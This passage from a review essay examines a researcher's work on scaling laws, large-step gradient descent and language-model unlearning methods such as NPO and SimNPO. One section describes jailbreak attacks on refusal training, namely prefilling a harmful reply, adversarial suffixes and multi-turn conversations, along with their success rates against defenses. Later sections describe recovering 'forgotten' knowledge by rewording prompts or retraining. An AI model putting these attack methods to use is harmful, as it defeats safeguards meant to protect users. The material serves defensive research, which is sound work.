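Experiments with language models support the general pattern. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens (word pieces). For each number of passes, they worked out how much fresh data would have given the same loss. Repetition was nearly as good as fresh data for roughly the first five passes, and larger datasets could be repeated more. According to their fit for 1 billion tokens, repeated data is worth three quarters as much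 as fresh data at about 5.2 passes. This number of passes grew only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, more slowly than the power law that Lin, Wu and Bartlett derived. Yan and colleagues also sharpened the theory for linear regression by deriving formulas for the value of repeated data that are exact for large $N$.

### Comparison with language models

Lin and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that language models follow a simple scaling law because strong regularization keeps their variance small. Most of these models had been trained on one or a few passes over their data, and an earlier study had found that the simple law failed with up to seven passes.

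A more direct test came from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited training to 200 million tokens and tuned the number of passes for each model size. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, as classical theory would predict. They then tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters similar to the one in ridge regression, and found that the best value was about 30 times the usual one for the largest models. The loss now fell steadily with size, close to

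$$3.43+\frac{0.05}{M^{1.02}},$$

with $M$ in billions. This fits the conjecture well, although the curve rests on only four model sizes. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered the estimated limit further, from 3.43 to 3.34.

The linear model has also been a template for other predictions. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) extended it to training data from several domains, such as code and books. They assumed that domains share common skills but differ in rare ones. Their formula has far fewer constants than leading earlier ones, and after fitting it on small models, they used it to predict effective mixtures for larger models. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) used a related theory in experiments to fit and predict the whole training loss curve of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

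The theory matches the measured exponents less well. In its basic linear form, the data exponent must equal $a_1/(1+a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the model-size exponent. Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, close to the original estimate of 0.28. But Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. The theory can't produce a data exponent larger than the size exponent, even with the extra parameter $b$.

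Its advice on budgets also conflicts with measurements. If data should always grow faster than the model, the best number of tokens per parameter must rise with the compute budget $C$. In *Skaling* (2026), the measured ratio falls roughly like $C^{-0.14}$ in a collection of training runs called Farseer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also analyzes Farseer, but finds that the best model size grows like $C^{1/2}$, which keeps the ratio constant. The two results disagree, but neither shows a rise. Even the Chinchilla formula is only approximate. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), more flexible regressions fit the original 245 data points better, and the results suggest that the exponent for model size changes with size.

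The assumption about the data is one likely reason for the mismatch. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) kept the random sketch but made most features zero in most examples, just as rare words are absent from most texts. They also trained the model to completion. In this setup, model size and data have the same exponent when the features are Gaussian, but different exponents when the features are sparse enough, because some rare features never appear in the dataset.

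A deeper limitation is that the sketch is fixed, while a language model learns its own features. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that theories with fixed features therefore offer limited guidance. Their alternative starts from the text. The correlation between two tokens fades with their distance $n$, roughly like $n^{-r}$, and sampling noise in a dataset of $P$ tokens is of order $1/\sqrt P$. A model can therefore only use context up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2r)}$. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls like $n^{-g}$ as the context grows, the reducible loss falls like

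$$P^{-g/(2r)} .$$

They measured $g$ and $r$ on two text collections, and the exponents given by the formula closely matched those of small transformers trained on the same text. The linear theory offers no comparable way to get its exponents from text. Experiments described in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also suggest that the linear theory is limited. Networks with fixed features followed the linear scaling laws, but networks that learned features did better with the same amount of computation.

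The papers on linear regression are therefore most useful for explaining how variance can stay hidden and why repeated data eventually loses its value. They aren't a sound basis for choosing the size of a real model.

### Gradient descent with large steps

Lin's third paper with Bartlett is about the speed of training in logistic regression, a standard classification method that Zhang and Lin also use in their analysis of unlearning. Each example is a vector $x_i$ of length at most 1 with a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of $w^\top x_i$. The loss is the average of $\ln(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i})$, and the results also cover the simpler exponential loss, the average of $e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}$.

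The data is linearly separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. The margin $\gamma$ measures how easily this can be done. It is the largest number for which some vector $w^*$ of length 1 satisfies

$$y_i\,x_i^\top w^*\ge\gamma\quad\text{for every example.}$$

Textbook analyses of gradient descent require steps small enough that the loss falls every time. In practice, though, the loss of a neural network often goes up and down during successful training. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), including Lin, analyzed steps of size roughly $\eta$ divided by the current loss. The steps grow as the loss falls, which makes up for the shrinking gradient. They proved that after $1/\gamma^2$ steps, the average of all the parameter vectors so far has a loss of at most

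$$e^{-\gamma^2\eta/4} .$$

Increasing $\eta$ can make the guaranteed loss as small as one likes. With a margin of 0.1, for example, 100 steps with $\eta=5{,}600$ guarantee a loss below $10^{-6}$. Doubling $\eta$ lowers the bound to $10^{-12}$ after the same 100 steps. The best earlier guarantee for this algorithm covered only small step sizes and required a number of steps proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$.

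A dataset of two points with label 1, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.5), shows why large steps help. The margin is 0.1, and the best direction is along the first coordinate. With the exponential loss, each step adds $\eta$ times a weighted average of the two points, with nearly all the weight on whichever one the model gets most wrong. If $\eta=1{,}000$, the first coordinate of $w$ grows by 100 at every step, while the second takes the values 200, −300, 600, 100, −400, 500 and 0. The loss is enormous after several of these steps, but after the seventh the model classifies both points correctly with a loss of $e^{-70}$. The eighth step overshoots and the loss rises again, which is why the theorem uses an average.

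If the loss must never rise, $\eta$ can be at most about 5.6 in this example. The first coordinate then grows so slowly that reaching $e^{-70}$ takes more than 1,200 steps. The general proof also uses the fact that every step makes progress along $w^*$, and over enough steps this progress outweighs the overshooting in other directions.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any small margin $\gamma$ and number of examples $n$, there is a dataset on which every method that relies only on gradients of the full loss needs at least

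$$\min\left\{\frac{\ln n}{8\ln 2},\;\frac{1}{30\gamma^2}\right\}$$

steps to classify all the examples correctly. The second term matches the $1/\gamma^2$ guarantee up to a constant, so no such method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. But the match requires a dataset whose size is exponential in $1/\gamma^2$. For a million examples the bound is never more than 2.5 steps, however small the margin. Methods with momentum, which reuse part of earlier steps, have guarantees that grow only like $1/\gamma$ for a fixed $n$. In the version for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract that the match holds when the sample size is unrestricted. Lin is a co-author of that version and of the 2025 preprint, but not of the ICML conference version, *Gradient Descent Converges Arbitrarily Fast for Logistic Regression* (2025).

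The Perceptron, an early classification algorithm, also needs at most $1/\gamma^2$ corrections. It adds one misclassified example at a time to its weights, much like the gradient descent described above when $\eta$ is large.

The upper bound extends to certain two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, but the data must still be linearly separable. The bound also concerns only the training loss, so it doesn't show that large steps lead to better predictions on new data. In *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) proved that large steps also help when the loss includes a penalty on large weights, reducing the number of steps from order $\kappa$ to order $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic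 Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, determined up to logarithmic factors how long the unstable phase can last before the loss starts to fall steadily.

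## Language model unlearning and safety training

Lin's research on unlearning aims to undo part of a language model's training. Models memorize some of their training data, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to remove some of it. A model may reveal private details such as social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted books, or help someone develop a biological weapon. Privacy laws in the European Union and California also give people a right to have their data deleted.

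The surest way to remove the influence of unwanted data (the forget set) is to retrain the model from scratch without it, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model to match what retraining would produce, without changing its behavior on the rest of the data (the retain set).

### Why gradient ascent ruins a model

Many earlier methods relied on gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, gradient ascent minimizes the average of

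$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This quantity has no lower bound, so the process never finishes. The model will almost never produce an answer with probability $e^{-100}$, yet pushing that probability down to $e^{-200}$ lowers the quantity by as much as the drop from 1 to $e^{-100}$ did. The updates don't shrink as the answer becomes less likely, and they keep changing parameters that the model needs for everything else.

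Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, forgetting improved briefly before the model lost its general abilities. When they asked who the first US president was, it kept repeating the fragment "narr". Stopping early can prevent this, but they found no reliable way to predict when to stop.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the solution Zhang and colleagues proposed, adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train models on human preferences. Each DPO example has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, and the loss is

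$$-\frac1\beta\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, meaning the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the dispreferred answer becomes less likely.

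In unlearning, the forget-set answer is dispreferred and there is no preferred answer. Dropping the $y_w$ term and doubling the constant in front gives the NPO loss for one example:

$$\frac2\beta\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}.$$

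Suppose $\beta=0.1$. At the start the model equals the reference model, so $W=1$ and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{10}$, the weight is about 0.54, and after a factor of $e^{50}$ it is about 0.013. For an answer of 50 tokens, a factor of $e^{50}$ means each token has become about 2.7 times less likely on average. By then the answer contributes little to the NPO update, while gradient ascent would still give it full weight. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 for every answer and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

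Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves away from the starting model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The proof covers two-class logistic regression, the model used in Lin's work with Bartlett on step sizes. It assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the model has parameters, that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that training uses only the forget set. After $t$ steps, the change in the model's scores on those examples is proportional to $t$ under gradient ascent but grows like $\log t$ under NPO. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore multiplies the change by 1,000 under gradient ascent and only about doubles it under NPO. The theorem doesn't measure lost abilities directly, and NPO also keeps drifting, so the result supports the claim that NPO slows collapse but not that it prevents it permanently.

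### Forgetting invented authors

The main experiments use TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors. GPT-4 made up the authors, so a model can't know them from anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 percent).

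Zhang (2026) explains the two main scores in a Berkeley dissertation, *Statistical and Optimization Principles for Understanding and Controlling Foundation Models*. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, each model has a ratio, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether these ratios follow the same distribution in both models, and a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. A high forget quality means only that the test found no difference, which is weak evidence when the forget set has 40 questions, as in the 1 percent task.

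Some older methods also passed the 1 percent task, but only versions of NPO passed at 5 percent. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss, a term that adds ordinary training on the retain set, passed while keeping most of the model's utility. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper that introduced a variant called SimNPO, gives exact scores for the 5 percent task. The last column measures how closely the model's answers about retained authors match the correct text.

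| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Match on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

NPO is far better at forgetting, but the utility score understates its side effects. The match on authors the model should have remembered fell by half.

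Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that a moderate retain loss also improved forgetting. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. For example, when asked what an invented author's parents did for a living, their unlearned model answered a blacksmith and a midwife instead of an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. A retrained model would also have to guess, so the wrong answer counts as a success on the benchmark, though a user might prefer "I don't know."

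They also tried to remove half of the authors. With the standard settings, NPO's forget quality was about 0.001, which fails the test but is far better than the other methods' scores. When they gave the retain loss five times its usual weight, forget quality rose above 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55. With a weight of 12, NPO also passed when they removed 90 percent. Zhang notes that these larger tests measured forgetting only on questions from the standard 10 percent set, because TOFU has the necessary reworded answers only for those.

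### SimNPO and the reference model

Chongyu Fan, Jiancheng Liu and Lin share first authorship of *Simplicity Prevails*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. They traced some of NPO's remaining errors to its comparison with the reference model, a problem they call reference model bias. NPO trains the model to make each answer less likely than it was before, regardless of how likely it was at first. If the model had memorized one answer and barely learned another, both start with $W=1$, and their weights shrink equally when their probabilities fall by the same factor. The memorized answer may then still be fairly likely, while NPO has made needless updates to suppress the other. On the 5 percent task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 for the shorter half, which are harder to forget.

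SimNPO removes the reference model and divides by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

$$-\frac2\beta\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

The margin $\gamma$ is usually zero. The gradient ascent update then has the weight

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2p^\beta}{1+p^\beta},\qquad p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $p$ is the typical probability of one token. With $\beta=1$, an answer with $p=0.9$ starts with about five times the weight of an equally long answer with $p=0.1$. Dividing by length matters because the update for a long answer is a sum over more tokens and would otherwise tend to dominate.

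On TOFU, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, with slightly better utility. Fan and colleagues also tested it on MUSE, a benchmark for removing real news articles and books. These scores measure how well each model answers questions about the text:

| Model | News to forget | News to retain | Books to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.9 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained | 33.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
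| NPO | 56.9 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 44.8 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

SimNPO does better than NPO in every column but is still far from matching a retrained model. It leaves too much knowledge of the news articles. It removes too much knowledge of the books, scoring zero on the material to be forgotten, while a model never trained on the books scores 28.9.

*Choose Your Anchor Wisely*, a 2024 workshop paper by Jingyu Zhu, Zhang, Lin and Mei, is about unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images.

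### Combining unlearning with refusal training

In 2025 Lin helped apply NPO to a different safety problem, jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), an ICML paper which Lin and Mei co-authored, describes jailbreaks as a growing risk as models enter critical fields.

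They first examined DPO, with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the dispreferred one. Its loss depends only on how much more likely the refusal has become relative to the harmful reply. With $\beta=0.5$, once that ratio has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, the update has less than 1 percent of its full weight, even if the refusal itself has become no more likely. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. After such an opening, the DPO-trained model was even less likely to refuse than the original model.

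Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), adds two losses together:

$$-\log\pi_\theta\big(\text{refusal}\mid \text{request},\ \text{start of harmful reply}\big)\;+\;\text{NPO loss on the harmful reply}.$$

The first teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to comply, and the push toward refusal doesn't fade as the gap widens. The second makes the harmful reply less likely. A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on tokens such as "cannot" that turn a reply into a refusal. Both versions also train on harmless requests to preserve the model's abilities. For Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded at these rates:

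| Training | Prefilling | Added suffix (GCG) | Conversation over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows suggests that refusal training accounts for most of the protection against prefilling, and that adding NPO, the unlearning part, removes roughly a quarter of the attacks that still succeed. NPO removes about a third of the remaining successful suffix attacks, in which an algorithm searches for a string of text to add to the request. W-DOOR barely affected performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 41 to 44 percent.

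None of the versions protects this model much in longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data lacks such conversations. Representation rerouting, an earlier defense that changes the model's internal response to harmful content, did much better in longer conversations and against suffixes, but much worse against prefilling. DOOR therefore clearly improves on DPO but is not the best defense against every attack.

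### What should replace a forgotten answer

NPO lowers the probability of an answer without specifying what the model should say instead. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider this lack of a positive signal NPO's central limitation. In one of their examples, the NPO model repeats the words "nor" and "hopefully" many times when asked about an author it was meant to forget. In another, it gives the wrong name for an author it should have remembered.

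Their alternative, DiPO, gets a positive signal from the model's own next-token predictions. It makes two copies of those predictions, one with the most confident choices weakened and one with them strengthened, then trains the model toward the first and away from the second. On TOFU's 10 percent task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86, compared with 0.45 for the best competing method.

An experiment in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) supports the criticism. The goal was to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks, forget particular sequences of actions while still completing the tasks. NPO reduced the success rate from 91.5 to 1.2 percent. Adding examples of other ways to do the same tasks raised it to 87.9 percent.

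Zhang and colleagues had already tried the most obvious positive signal in 2024, using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. After this training, the model answered that it didn't know who the first US president was. Qin and colleagues agree that stock replies often damage other knowledge and better replacements usually take expertise to write. Zhang and colleagues say that methods for generating replacement answers complement NPO, and their retain loss already provides some positive training.

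*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers a partial defense of NPO. In tests on TOFU with two small Llama models, it finds evidence that NPO steers a model toward a stable target even though the loss doesn't specify one. That target isn't necessarily good, however, and the agent experiment shows how harmful it can be to give a model no alternative.

### Whether the knowledge is really gone

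Tests based on outputs may not distinguish a model that suppresses a fact from one that never learned it, because both can give the same answers. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that most gradient-based methods only suppress outputs and may leave the knowledge in the parameters.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tests six unlearning methods, including two versions of NPO. Changing the prompt often recovered the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and methods that resisted this tended to damage the model broadly. A deleted fact may also be recoverable from related facts the model retains, a problem that *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tries to address.

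Further training can also restore unlearned knowledge. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning mostly changes a few dominant patterns in a model's internal activity and leaves the weaker ones intact. Retraining on some of the forgotten data restores the dominant patterns first, which would explain why unlearning is easy to reverse.

One result favors NPO. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) recovers private information from models after further training on other data. The same procedure recovered almost nothing extra from GPT-2 Medium after NPO. In the more strongly unlearned version, the recovery rate was 32 percent both before and after the further training, so NPO hadn't removed all the private information, but the training didn't increase recovery. The test covers only one small, old model.

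Lin and coauthors don't claim to have solved this problem. The NPO paper's goal is to match the behavior of a model retrained without the forget set, and it leaves adversarial prompts to future work. Fan and colleagues tested retraining on part of the forget set and found that forget quality declined with both methods, though more slowly with SimNPO than with NPO. Neither method should therefore be the only safeguard for dangerous knowledge in a model that other people can retrain.

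### NPO among current methods

Independent comparisons generally confirm that NPO is gentler than gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO forgets less strongly but preserves the rest of the model better. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO, SimNPO and the related method AltPO had the best forget quality on all three standard TOFU tasks, with fairly stable utility.

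NPO did less well in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), which reports scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Unlearning with NPO reduced the original model's score from 58.5 to 43.7, close to the 42.6 for gradient ascent with a retain loss. The score was 49.5 with SimNPO and 57.5 with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. The paper wrongly attributes the drop under NPO in part to a loss that grows without bound; the NPO loss approaches zero as an answer becomes unlikely. Its other explanation, that a model can satisfy NPO by making arbitrary, unrelated tokens very likely, is more plausible.

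*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a Llama model. SimNPO ranked first among methods that push the model away from its original answers, while RMU and DPO each led one of the other two families. However, *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compares eight methods on ten measures, shows that overall rankings can change greatly depending on how the scores are combined.

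NPO is now more a standard baseline than the leading method. Researchers also use it for new purposes. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), for example, builds on NPO to stop models from inventing software package names. Of Lin's two methods, SimNPO is usually better for removing specific facts. For removing hazardous knowledge, RMU has done less damage to general ability.
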